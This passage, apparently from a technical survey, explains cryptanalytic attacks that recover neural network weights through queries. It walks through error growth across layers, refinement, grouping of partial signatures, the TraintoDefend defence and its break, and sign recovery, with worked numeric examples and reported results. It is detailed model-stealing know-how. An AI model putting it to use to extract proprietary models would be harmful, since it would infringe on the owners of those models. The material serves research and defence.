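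Such a row is harder to measure than one in the first layer because the attacker can't change one hidden value at a time. Carlini and colleagues instead move the input in several random directions, use the extracted layers to calculate how the hidden values change, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights. This doesn't give the weights for hidden neurons that are inactive at the critical point, so the attacker has to recover those from other critical points.

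### When layers come from different extractions

This automatic agreement depends on measuring each layer through the copy's own earlier layers. Suppose a second attacker extracts the example network, finds its neurons in the original order, and scales each row so that its largest weight has size 1. The hidden rows are then (0.5, 1) and (1, −1/3), and least squares gives the outgoing weights 4 and 3. Both copies are correct, but combining the first attacker's hidden layer with the second attacker's output layer produces 4·2 + 3·4 = 20 instead of 14 for the input (2, 1).

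Comparing the two hidden layers is enough to work out the conversion. The rows (1, 2) and (0.5, 1) point in the same direction and the other two rows are identical, so swapping the hidden values and halving the one from the target's first neuron restores the output of 14. The conversion can't be worked out from the second attacker's output layer alone, so anyone who wants to reuse a layer should also keep the previous layer's incoming weights.

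The same mismatch can arise when researchers test an extraction method on a deep layer by itself, which they often do by giving the attacker the target's true earlier layers. The columns of the recovered matrix then follow the target's order and scales, but its rows are still in the order the attack found them. If the next layer is tested in the same way, its columns also follow the target, so they won't match those rows. A method can therefore pass the test at every layer without producing a network that works.

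Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, use the target's true earlier layers in this way and call the result assisted extraction. They fix the neuron order and scales before comparing earlier layers, because a mismatch in those layers can change what a recovered row means. They also note that a set of accurate weight directions does not necessarily make a useful classifier.

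### How errors spread

The next layer can compensate for any positive scale, but not for an error in direction. Suppose the attacker recovers the example's second neuron as (1, −0.3) instead of (1, −1/3), with a bias of 0.2 so that its value is still zero at the critical point (1, 4). On the input (2, 1) its value is 1.9 instead of 2, which is 5% too low. On (1, 0) it is 1.2 instead of 4/3, which is 10% too low, so no single outgoing weight can correct both errors. The attacker uses these slightly wrong hidden values to set up the equations for the next layer's weights, so those equations are slightly wrong too.

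Such errors grow quickly from layer to layer. According to Carlini and colleagues, measuring slopes in 64-bit arithmetic recovers the first layer's weights to within about 10⁻⁶. In the second layer the error is already about 10⁻⁴, which can make the third layer impossible to recover.

Biswas and colleagues prove a bound that helps to explain this growth. It applies to a related attack in which the attacker sees only labels but also recovers a row of a deep layer's weight matrix by solving linear equations that depend on the earlier layers. The sine of the angle between the recovered row and the true one is at most 2ε/δ, where ε combines the errors in the earlier layers with those in the new measurements, and δ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the exact system. A small δ means that some wrong rows satisfy the equations almost as well as the right one. If ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, the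 bound is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so a badly conditioned system can greatly magnify a small error. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) also reports that errors accumulate with depth when the attacker sees only labels.

### Refining each layer before the next

Carlini and colleagues limit this growth by improving each layer before they start on the next. For each neuron, they use the copy to calculate inputs at which the neuron's value should be zero. This takes no queries. Because the copy is slightly wrong, the target's neuron is only close to zero at these inputs, so they search along a short line through each one for the true critical point. They then calculate the hidden values hᵢ that reach the neuron at the corrected points and solve

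w·hᵢ + b = 0 for all i

for the weights w and bias b. The new equations depend on where the critical points are, which the attacker can measure more precisely than a small change in slope. Multiplying w and b by the same number still solves them, so refinement corrects the direction and leaves the scale free.

The short search sometimes finds another neuron's critical point by mistake, and a few such errors could ruin an ordinary least-squares fit. Carlini and colleagues use a fitting method less sensitive to outliers, and keep the old weights if the new ones are no better. Refinement reduces the relative error in a layer's weights from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, provided the earlier layers are already precise.

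An experiment in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) indicates how much this matters. PReLU is a version of Leaky ReLU in which each neuron has its own learned slope for negative values, so the attacker must recover these slopes too. One of the paper's two methods estimates the slopes directly and cannot refine them. The other treats them as part of the next layer's weights, so refining those weights also refines the slopes.

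On a network with 32 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the largest slope error without refinement was about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the first layer and 0.03 in the second, roughly 17,000 times as large. The copy's output could be wrong by 0.55. With refinement, the slope errors were about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ in the first layer and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the second, and the output error was at most about 10⁻⁶. For networks with only one hidden layer, extraction was about equally accurate with and without refinement.

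Refinement can be slow, and it doesn't always work. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports that refinement took up to 33 times as long as extracting the signatures for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Chen and colleagues found that in networks with 784 inputs and two hidden layers, refinement failed to reduce the error for some neurons, which made deeper layers unrecoverable. This happened with both ReLU and PReLU, and they could not identify what the affected neurons had in common.

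### When the choice of scale matters

The attacker can choose any positive scale for a neuron in exact arithmetic, but a bad choice can reduce accuracy when numbers are rounded. Setting the first incoming weight to 1 means dividing the whole row by that weight. If that weight is close to zero, its relative error is large, and the division passes the error on to every other weight. Carlini and colleagues therefore choose which weight to divide by according to how consistent the measurements are.

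Very different scales within a layer also make the next layer harder to measure. In Liu and colleagues' example, a network trained on MNIST, the scale factors in the second layer ranged from 0.56 to 161.71, apart from one that was zero. For one neuron in the third layer, the true ratios of the second and third weights to the first were 0.92 and −1.08, but the attack returned 0.95 and −1.13.

They fix this by rescaling the columns of the linear system so that all entries lie between −1 and 1, solving it, and then undoing the rescaling. In the example, this gave the correct ratios to two decimal places. Across the third layer of that network, it made the initial weight estimates about ten times as precise and raised the share of critical points that the attack could assign to a neuron from 88.9% to 96.2%. The order of the neurons has no comparable effect, because reordering the columns of a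 linear system doesn't change its sensitivity to errors.

### Results of the 2020 attack

Carlini and colleagues tested networks with up to three hidden layers. Each name in the table lists the layer widths from input to output, so 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output. The worst-case output error is an upper bound over the whole tested input region. The weight error is the largest difference for any single weight, after matching the copy's neuron order and scales to the target's.

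| Network | Queries | Worst-case output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 600,000 (2^19.2) | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 3.0 million (2^21.5) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 66,000 (2^16.0) | 3.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 140,000 (2^17.1) | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | 7.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 230,000 (2^17.8) | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 370,000 (2^18.5) | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

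The new attack extracted the 784-128-1 network, which was trained on MNIST and has about 100,000 weights, in less than an hour with about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight. The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used only about 1.2 million queries on this network, but its worst-case output error was about 34 and its largest weight error about 0.3. On 10-10-10-1, Rolnick and Körding's method needed 64 times as many queries as the new attack and had a worst-case output error of about 0.1. On 10-20-20-1, it failed in all ten attempts.

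These results show that an attacker can recover small networks almost exactly. They provide less evidence about deep ones, because only one of the six networks has three hidden layers and none has more. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* reports an attempt to extract a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. After 36 hours, the attack had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth.

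Liu and colleagues later got much further with the same kind of network by changing how the attack selects and combines measurements. They also refine each layer with critical points collected at the start, which avoids most of the extra work. Their tests of the same architecture with the target's true earlier layers and with extracted ones show the effect of accumulated errors. They counted only effective weights, meaning those that can influence the output on the permitted inputs. Given the true earlier layers, the attack recovered at least 93% of these weights in every layer from the fourth onwards. When it relied on its own extracted layers, the share fell from 99.6% in the fourth layer to 91.6% in the fifth and 76.4% in the seventh, where the attack stopped.

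The complete attack could copy narrower networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The copy of one trained on MNIST had a relative output error of at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ on about 75% of the input region. For one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the error was at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on about 74%. The remaining inputs mostly depend on weights that the attack did not recover. Liu and colleagues name rounding error as the main remaining obstacle to extracting deeper networks from start to finish.

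### Weaker outputs and wider layers

Many services return probabilities for each class instead of raw outputs. Chen and colleagues show that the attack still works, because the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities equals the difference between their raw outputs. The attacker chooses one class as a reference and extracts a network that computes the difference between every other class's raw output and that of the reference. Adding the same weights and bias to every class changes the raw outputs but not the probabilities, so the output layer has one more ambiguity. The hidden layers are unaffected, and the argument about their order and scale still holds.

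The widths of the layers impose a stricter limit. Chen and colleagues found that the 2020 attack fails on a 10-30-30-1 network. About half of the 30 neurons in the first hidden layer are active at a typical critical point, so a neuron in the second hidden layer has about 15 unknown weights from active neurons. But the attacker can move the input in only 10 independent directions, which gives at most 10 independent equations. A single critical point is therefore not enough to determine even these weights.

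## Assembling a deep neuron from partial measurements

A critical point in a deeper layer reveals a neuron's incoming weights only from the preceding neurons that are active at that point, usually about half of them, even when the attacker can move the input in enough directions. The first hidden layer doesn't have this problem, because the attacker controls its inputs directly.

Each measurement gives a fragment of the neuron's row, called a partial signature. Each fragment has its own unknown scale, even among fragments from the same neuron, because the neuron's effect on the output depends on which later neurons are active. The attacker also doesn't know which neuron a critical point belongs to.

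This creates an alignment problem within a single layer. The attacker has to decide which fragments belong to the same neuron and rescale them to match. If one half of a row is twice as large as it should be relative to the other, the row points in the wrong direction, and the next layer can't correct that.

### Joining two fragments

Carlini and colleagues join two fragments if the entries they share differ by a single constant factor c. Suppose the preceding layer has six neurons and the target neuron's incoming weights are (2, −4, 6, 3, −1, 5). The attacker has measured fragments A and B from this neuron and fragment C from a different neuron. Dashes mark missing weights.

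| Fragment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1.5 | – | – |
| B | – | – | −12 | −6 | 2 | −10 |
| C | – | – | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A and B joined | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

A and B share the third and fourth entries. Dividing A's values by B's gives 3/(−12) = −1/4 and 1.5/(−6) = −1/4, so c = −1/4. Multiplying B by c gives (3, 1.5, −0.5, 2.5), which fills the gaps in A. The joined row is half the true one, so only one unknown factor remains. The constant c can be negative because each fragment's sign is also unknown. Joining the fragments leaves one sign to find for the whole row.

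A and C overlap in the same two entries, but the ratios are 3/6 = 1/2 and 1.5/2 = 3/4. No single scaling constant fits both, so the fragments come from different neurons.

Two fragments that share only one entry always pass, since some factor relates any two non-zero numbers. Each further shared entry tests whether the same factor still applies. The rule is reliable as long as no two neurons in the layer have proportional weights on the shared entries.

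If each preceding neuron were active at a random half of the critical points, the chance of a given weight being missing from all ten fragments would be 1 in 1,024. In practice some neurons are rarely active, so random searching leaves some weights missing. The attacker then starts from a known critical point and follows the neuron's boundary as it bends, looking for regions where the preceding neurons with missing weights are active. Once the row is complete, the attacker can compute the bias from any of the neuron's critical points.

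### Grouping noisy fragments

Measured entries are never exactly proportional, so Carlini and colleagues allow for errors. They first divide each fragment by one of its weights. They then build a graph in which each fragment is a node, and link two fragments if more than log d₀ of their entries agree to within about 10⁻⁵, where d₀ is the number of inputs to the network. For 784 inputs, this means at least seven entries. All fragments linked directly or through other fragments count as one neuron.

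Two fragments that share no entries can be in the same group because a third fragment overlaps with both. However, a single false link merges the groups of two different neurons.

Within a group, the attacker still has to find accurate conversion factors. For each pair of fragments, Carlini and colleagues divide the shared entries and take the median ratio as the factor, using the standard deviation to estimate its error. The median limits the effect of a weight close to zero, whose ratio can be very inaccurate.

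Converting between two fragments through a third is sometimes more accurate than using the direct factor. Suppose the direct factor between fragments A and B is 3.1, with an estimated error of 0.2. The factor from A to a third fragment X is 2.00 with an error of 0.01, and the factor from X to B is 1.50 with an error of 0.02. Going through X gives 2.00 · 1.50 = 3.00 with an estimated error of 0.03, which replaces 3.1. The procedure repeats such replacements until none lowers an estimated error, then converts the whole group to the scale of the fragment with the smallest total error.

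### Signatures as the bottleneck

Carlini and colleagues considered sign recovery the slow part of the attack, and later researchers concentrated on speeding up that step. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* combined the original signature extraction with a faster sign method and found that extracting signatures now took nearly all the time. In the third layer of an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, the signatures took about 19 hours and the signs about half a second.

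Even an early layer was harder to extract from a deeper network. The second layer of an MNIST network, with 16 neurons, took an average of 19 seconds when the network had two hidden layers and 470 seconds when it had eight. Results also varied with the random seed. On the second layer of the network with three hidden layers, three runs each took more than 1,000 seconds and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong, while another run took 54 seconds and got every neuron right.

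Networks trained on images were also harder to extract than networks trained on random data. The paper attributes this to neurons that are rarely active, because inputs that activate them are hard to find.

Some of this work was unnecessary. The attack searched at random until it had at least three critical points for every neuron, so it kept collecting and comparing fragments of neurons it had already completed. Discarding these extra fragments roughly halved the extraction time for a layer of 64 neurons. But the attack still stalled in the fourth layer of the eight-layer network, and Liu and colleagues showed that more computing time would not have been enough. In deeper layers, some of the fragments are wrong, and some groups don't correspond to any neuron in the layer.

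### Too few independent directions

The 10-30-30-1 network had too few inputs to determine a neuron's active weights from one critical point. In deeper networks, an earlier hidden layer can cause the same shortage of equations. Suppose two first-layer neurons and three second-layer neurons are active near a critical point in the third layer. The three second-layer values depend on only two numbers, so they can change in only two independent directions, which gives two equations for three unknown weights. A least-squares solver still returns an answer, but it is usually wrong.

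The risk grows with depth because a single earlier layer with too few active neurons is enough to cause the problem. In an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the critical points in the fourth layer gave a unique solution.

Liu and colleagues keep the whole set of possible solutions for each critical point and look for a row that two sets have in common. Suppose the true weights are (1, 2, 3, 4), all four preceding neurons are active at both of two critical points, and each point leaves one direction undetermined. The first point allows every row of the form (3 + s, −s, 3, 4). The second, whose scale is twice as large, allows every row of the form (2, 4, t, 2 + t). Setting the first equal to c times the second gives

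3 + s = 2c, −s = 4c, 3 = ct and 4 = c(2 + t).

The first two equations give c = 1/2 and s = −2, and the third gives t = 6. The fourth then holds, since 4 = 8/2, so the two points pass the test. Substituting s = −2 gives the correct row (1, 2, 3, 4), which neither point could have determined alone.

In general, if the two solution sets have k and m free parameters, there are 1 + k + m unknowns, including c. Liu and colleagues require more shared entries than this, so at least one equation is left over as a check. With no free parameters, the condition reduces to the 2020 rule with at least two shared entries.

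This change made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable in the same network. Comparing three solution sets at a time would have made more of them usable but slowed the attack considerably.

### False neurons from deeper layers

Many of the critical points the attacker finds belong to layers beyond the one under attack. Carlini and colleagues expected fragments from such points to be inconsistent with one another, so the original attack accepted any group of at least three fragments as a neuron of the target layer.

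The example network shows why this can fail once we add the second-layer neuron from earlier, which sums the two hidden values and subtracts 10. This neuron's critical points include (2, 1) and (2.25, 0), where both first-layer neurons are active. At both points, an attacker trying to extract the first layer gets weights proportional to (4, 1), because (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (4, 1). The two measurements agree, but neither first-layer neuron has these weights.

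Where only the second first-layer neuron is active, the deeper neuron instead appears to have the weights (3, −1). A real first-layer neuron has the same weights, and only the bias, −9 instead of 1, distinguishes the two.

Two critical points of a deeper neuron give matching fragments whenever the same neurons are active in the target layer and in every layer between it and the deeper neuron. This is common in narrow networks, because each pattern of active neurons covers a large region of the input space.

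Liu and colleagues filter out these false neurons in two stages. Before grouping, they use each fragment to calculate about 100 points where its boundary should cross the boundaries of neurons already extracted. They then query the target to check whether these points lie on the fragment's boundary. If any point does not, the boundary must have bent at a neuron that the attacker has not yet extracted, so the fragment belongs to a deeper layer. In the example, the line 4x₁ + x₂ = 9 stops being the deeper neuron's boundary at (18/7, −9/7). A deeper layer's boundary can still pass this test if none of the chosen points lies beyond a bend.

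After grouping, the extraction method discards groups less than a tenth as large as the largest. It also discards a group if it matches many of the critical points already rejected as too deep, or if it matches a few of them and is missing at least half of its weights. These thresholds come from experiments on networks with eight hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons, and no criterion is conclusive by itself.

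Wider networks have fewer false neurons. In a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, the attack on the fourth layer used 100,000 critical points and produced 189 groups of at least three fragments. Only three groups were false, and none of those had more than four fragments. The main difficulty in wide networks is the time needed to compare solution sets. Fragments from deeper layers tend to have more widely varying weights, so the attacker can discard many of them before the comparison.

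### Weights that never appear in a fragment

Some weights remain missing no matter how many critical points the attacker collects. Suppose a network has one input x, and its first layer computes y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 2). A second-layer neuron computes y₁ + 5y₂ − 1 before activation. Its only critical point is at x = 1, where y₂ is inactive, so the weight 5 never appears in a fragment. But that weight affects the neuron's value for every x above 2. At x = 3 the correct value is 7, while a copy without the weight computes 2.

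Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable and distinguish them from weights that a longer search could find. The table gives their results for two MNIST networks with eight hidden layers when the attacker has the true earlier layers. The last column shows the share of inputs on which no missing weight affects the output.

| Width of hidden layers | Critical points per layer | Findable weights still missing | Unreachable weights | Unaffected inputs |
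|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000 | 11 | 8 | 74.1% |
| 8 | 6,000 | 5 | 8 | 74.8% |
| 16 | 3,000 | 25 | 0 | 71.4% |
| 16 | 6,000 | 7 | 0 | 79.5% |

The percentage of weights recovered is therefore a poor guide to how well the copy works, because a few missing weights can affect many inputs. In the narrower network, 19 missing weights affect about a quarter of all inputs. Doubling the number of critical points hardly helps, because it still doesn't recover the unreachable weights.

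### Several copies of each fragment

When Abad and colleagues measure all of a network's outputs at once, each critical point gives several copies of the same fragment at different scales. For a neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) that affects one output by 2 and another by −1, the copies are (2, 4) and (−1, −2). The attacker doesn't need to test whether the copies belong together, since they come from the same critical point.

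To combine the copies, Abad and colleagues put them in the rows of a matrix and use its singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best fits all the rows. Outputs that the neuron affects strongly count for more, which helps because a weak effect is easily lost in rounding error. If only one neuron has switched, there should be only one large singular value, so a second one suggests to the attacker that the measurement mixes several neurons.

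For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the columns of the matrix are proportional to the neuron's outgoing weights, here (2, −1), whichever earlier neurons are active. In principle, this could show that two fragments belong to the same neuron even if they share no entries. The experiments do not test this, because they use networks with only one hidden layer, where every measurement covers the whole row. For deeper layers, Abad and colleagues propose the 2020 joining rule together with a version of Liu and colleagues' method for intersecting solution sets.

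### A defence that makes neurons alike

Grouping works only if different neurons have clearly different weights. Kurian and Aysu's defence TraintoDefend, published in 2025, deliberately makes them similar. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖².

The sum runs over selected pairs of neurons in the protected layer, wᵢ and wⱼ are their incoming weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The defence adds no computation once the network is in use. The defender can choose to protect only the first layer, since an attacker who can't recover it can't move on to the next.

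Kurian and Aysu expected similar neurons to switch on and off together, so that a measured change in slope would mix their weights. According to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues confirm that the original attack fails on such networks, but show that joint switching is not the main reason.

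Suppose the attacker is at a critical point of neuron i, where neuron j has the value zⱼ before activation. In the first layer, stepping a distance ε in both directions along a line with direction δ crosses both neurons' boundaries only if

|zⱼ| < ε |wⱼ · δ|.

Similar weights don't make zⱼ small. If neuron i has weights (1, 2) and bias 0, and neuron j has weights (1.01, 2) and bias 0.5, then at neuron i's critical point (2, −1), zⱼ is 0.52. A step of 10⁻⁴ changes zⱼ by at most about 0.0002, so neuron j doesn't switch.

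Wu and colleagues tested this on six protected MNIST networks, using 1,571 directions at each critical point. With steps of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ or less, no measurement crossed more than one first-layer boundary. With steps of 10⁻⁴, 15 of 301,632 measurements on one network crossed more than one, and none did on the other five. With steps of 10⁻³, multiple crossings occurred on all six networks, but in at most about 3% of the measurements.

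The defence works by causing the grouping rule to link measurements of different neurons. In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, the rule links two measurements of a neuron with 784 inputs if ten of their scaled weights agree, however much the other 774 differ. Different neurons with similar weights easily meet that threshold. The rule made no false links in four ordinary networks, but in the protected networks with the same architectures, false links involved every first-layer neuron. The protected network with eight neurons per layer had 83 false links, and the one with 64 had 50,074. Because groups grow through chains of links, these false links mixed measurements of different neurons together.

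### Comparing all the weights

Wu and colleagues' replacement rule, SimBreak, uses every weight that two measurements share. For measurements p and q, it finds the constant c that minimises ‖p − cq‖ and then calculates

‖p − cq‖ / ‖p‖,

which equals the sine of the angle between p and q. Suppose p = (1, 2, 3, 4) and q = (1, 2, 3, 5). A rule that requires only three matching entries would link them. SimBreak finds c = 34/39, and the distance is about 0.11. Two accurate measurements of the same neuron would have a distance close to zero, so a strict threshold separates p from q.

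This comparison can't distinguish neurons whose weights point in the same direction but whose biases differ. SimBreak therefore also multiplies q's bias by the same c and checks that the result matches p's bias. In the earlier example, this test would separate the real first-layer neuron with weights (3, −1) and bias 1 from the deeper neuron that appears to have the same weights but bias −9.

Making two neurons identical doesn't help the defender either because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the attacker can use one recovered signature for both.

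On the six protected networks, SimBreak recovered all the first-layer signatures, while the original rule recovered none. The largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The networks had two, three or eight hidden layers, with 8 to 64 neurons per layer. SimBreak needed 27 critical points for the narrowest network and about 200 for the widest, or roughly three per neuron.

These experiments cover only the first layer's signatures, not its signs or the later layers. Every first-layer measurement includes all of a neuron's weights. If a defender also made neurons similar in deeper layers, SimBreak would have to compare fragments that share fewer weights, and Wu and colleagues did not test how well it would separate those fragments.

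## Finding the sign of each neuron

A complete signature still fits two possible neurons, one with the recovered weights and bias and one with their negatives. The next layer can compensate for any positive scale factor, but a negative factor swaps the inputs where the neuron is active with those where it is inactive.

### The error that a wrong sign leaves

Let u be a neuron's value before activation. For every u,

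ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u.

If the neuron's outgoing weight is v, a copy with the wrong sign therefore contributes v·ReLU(u) − v·u instead of v·ReLU(u). The error is the linear term −v·u, which doesn't change the kink's position or size, so measuring the kink can't reveal the mistake.

For the second neuron of the example network, u = 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 and v = 1. With the wrong sign, the output at (2, 1) is 8 instead of 14, an error of −6. Refitting the output layer doesn't fix the copy. Outgoing weights of 8/3 and −6 with a bias of 10/3 give the right outputs on the three inputs from the earlier fit, (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2), but on (1, 1) the copy returns about 11.3 instead of 9.

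Later layers can correct the error only if they can reconstruct u from the other neurons' outputs. Suppose the inputs are never negative and the hidden layer has two more neurons that pass on x₁ and x₂ unchanged. Adding 3 and −1 to their outgoing weights and 1 to the output bias adds u back, which cancels the error. Most layers have no such combination of neurons. Flipping several neurons at once can also be harmless if their linear terms cancel, as in the extra symmetries described earlier.

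A neuron that is active on almost every input poses a related problem, because the attacker may find no critical point for it. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, the next layer should absorb the neuron's nearly linear effect, but this too is exact only if u can be reconstructed from the other outputs. The paper reports finding no such neurons in its trained networks.

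An uncorrected sign error does not always change the predicted class. The resulting error in the neuron's output is zero on the neuron's boundary and grows with |u|, where u is the neuron's value before the ReLU. Biswas and colleagues prove that a ReLU classifier's prediction stays the same if the winning class leads every other class by more than 2L|u|, where L is an upper bound on how much the later layers can amplify a change.

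A few wrong signs can make an extracted network much less accurate. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* reports a test on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons. One wrong sign in the second layer reduced accuracy, measured relative to the original network, to about 95%. Five wrong signs reduced it to between 55% and 68%, and 28 reduced it to about 27%.

### Trying every combination

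A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Carlini and colleagues avoided trying them all when they had enough control over a layer's inputs. They looked for a change of input that moves one neuron's value and leaves all the others in its layer fixed. If the output doesn't change, the neuron is inactive.

The method requires at least as many independent directions of movement as the layer has neurons. Inactive neurons in earlier layers remove some of these directions, so the method usually works in deeper layers only if each layer is about half as wide as the one before. For other networks, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs.

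*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* replaces this search with three faster methods. Its main test uses a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, ten outputs and about 1.2 million parameters. Each hidden layer therefore has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible combinations of signs.

At a typical input to this network, the attacker can move the values entering the second layer in about 127 independent directions. The number falls to about 80 for the third layer and 71 for the fourth, then stays near 68 from the fifth layer onwards. Each weight matrix mixes the remaining directions before the next ReLU removes any, so the number doesn't halve at every layer.

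### Solving for a whole layer at once

The first method uses one system of linear equations to find out which neurons are active near a chosen input. Let cⱼ be the effect of neuron j on the output there, which is zero if the neuron is inactive. The attacker makes small changes to the input, calculates from the signatures how much each neuron's value changes, and solves

change in output = Σ cⱼ · (change in neuron j).

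A wrong scale or sign in a signature alters the size or sign of cⱼ, but not whether it is zero.

Suppose the attacker has the signature (−1, −2) with bias 0 for the first neuron of the example network, which has the wrong sign, and (3, −1) with bias 1 for the second. Starting from (1, −1), raising x₁ by 0.1 increases the output by 0.3, and raising x₂ by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1. The equations are

−0.1c₁ + 0.3c₂ = 0.3 and −0.2c₁ − 0.1c₂ = −0.1,

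so c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1. The first neuron is inactive at (1, −1), but its signature gives the positive value 1 there, so the attacker must negate it. The second neuron is active and its signature gives 5, so that sign is right.

This method needs as many independent directions as Carlini and colleagues' method but solves one system of equations for the whole layer instead of one per neuron. It works in the first two layers of the CIFAR-10 network. The attacker can choose an input at which every first-layer neuron is active, so no directions disappear before the second layer.

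### Making one neuron stand out

Deeper layers need a method that works with fewer directions. The attacker starts at a critical point of the target neuron and chooses a small input change that moves the neuron's value as much as possible. This change should shift the values entering the layer in the available direction closest to parallel with the neuron's incoming weights. Negating the signature reverses this direction but doesn't alter the size of the effect, so the attacker can find a suitable change without knowing the sign.

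The attacker then takes the step in both directions and compares how much the output changes. The target neuron contributes only on its active side. The other neurons' contributions are equal in size but opposite in sign in the two directions, so the larger change is usually on the active side.

The comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose that, on the active side, the target neuron changes the output by 3 and the other neurons together change it by −2, for a total of 1. A step in the opposite direction changes the output by 2, so the attacker, who takes the side with the larger change to be the active one, picks the wrong side. When the contributions have opposite signs, the comparison is right only if the target's contribution is more than twice as large as the others' combined. If the target's contribution were 5, the two changes would be 3 and 2, and the attacker would pick the correct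 side.

The attacker therefore repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote. The neurons' effects on the output vary from point to point, so the same bad combination is unlikely to recur at all of them. The vote is more reliable when the network has several outputs, because the attacker can compare the changes in all of them together.

The method becomes gradually less reliable as the number of directions falls. For random weights, the paper estimates that having d directions in an n-dimensional layer multiplies the target neuron's movement by about √(d/n) and leaves the other neurons' movement nearly unchanged. With 68 directions and 256 neurons, the factor is about one half.

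### The last hidden layer

Voting is less useful in the last hidden layer. Each neuron there affects the output through a fixed outgoing weight, so a neuron with a small weight is hard to detect at every critical point. In the third method, the attacker instead measures these weights from the size of each kink, which is the same whether or not the sign is right, and then solves for the signs.

Suppose the attacker has the correct signature for the first neuron of the example network, but (−3, 1) with bias −1 for the second. The kinks give outgoing weights of 2 and 1. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 for a correct sign and 0 for a wrong one, and let b be the output bias.

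| Input | Values from the signatures | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 and −6 | 8s₁ + 6(1 − s₂) + b = 14 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and −4 | 2s₁ + 4(1 − s₂) + b = 6 |
| (0, 2) | 4 and 1 | 8s₁ + s₂ + b = 8 |

The solution is s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 and b = 0, so the attacker must negate the second signature. If flipping a group of neurons changes the function only by a constant, as in Ramakrishnan's three-neuron example, the equations have several solutions, and each gives a correct copy.

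### Half an hour for the CIFAR-10 network

Together, the three methods recovered all but three of the network's 2,048 signs in the first pass.

| Hidden layers | Method | Time | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One linear system | 16 seconds per layer | None |
| 3 to 7 | Voting over 200 critical points | 201 to 295 seconds per neuron | 3 of 1,280 |
| 8 | Fixed outgoing weights | 189 seconds for the layer | None |

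All three errors were in the seventh layer and came from narrow majorities. One neuron received 105 votes for the wrong sign and 95 for the right one. The attacker can therefore identify doubtful neurons and test them again.

The paper estimates a total time of about half an hour on a computer with 256 cores, one for each neuron in a layer. This is based on the average time per neuron, roughly four minutes for each of eight layers. An actual run would probably take longer, because each layer takes as long as its slowest neuron, and one neuron in the seventh layer took 684 seconds.

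The experiment also started with the signatures given, so it tested only sign recovery, not a complete extraction. Liu and colleagues point out that the extraction methods available at the time could not recover signatures in the deeper layers of such a network.

### Neurons that more votes do not fix

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* found that using more critical points often doesn't correct the remaining sign errors, contrary to the earlier paper's prediction. The share of correct signs levelled off after about 15 critical points, and some neurons' signs stayed wrong however many more the attacker used.

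These neurons tend to have weights close to those of others in the same layer, so any step that changes the value of one also changes the values of its neighbours. When the researchers made the weights of two such neurons more like those of their neighbours, the vote gave the wrong sign with high confidence. When they made the weights less alike, it gave the right one. TraintoDefend deliberately makes neurons alike, so it might also interfere with sign recovery, though the experiments that broke the defence did not test this.

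Reducing the number of critical points from 200 to 15 made sign recovery up to 14.8 times faster, according to the paper's summary, though its detailed results show 16.4 times on the smallest network.

For the doubtful neurons, the paper proposes extracting the next layer once for each combination of their signs. Five doubtful neurons require 32 parallel attempts, and the wrong ones should fail because their signatures don't lead to real critical points. The tested networks had at most ten such neurons, so 1,024 attempts would be enough. But a neuron counts as doubtful only if its majority is below 60%, and the wrongly recovered neurons had an average majority of 64%, so some errors could be missed.

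The number of attempts still doubles with each doubtful neuron. Liu and colleagues avoid this by combining two of the three faster methods, so they don't have to rely on narrow votes. They used this combination when they fully extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons.

### Other activation functions

The activation function determines whether the sign or the size of a neuron's weights matters. The table assumes that the outgoing weights and the next layer's biases change to compensate where possible.

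| Activation | Positive scaling | Sign flip | What the attacker must find |
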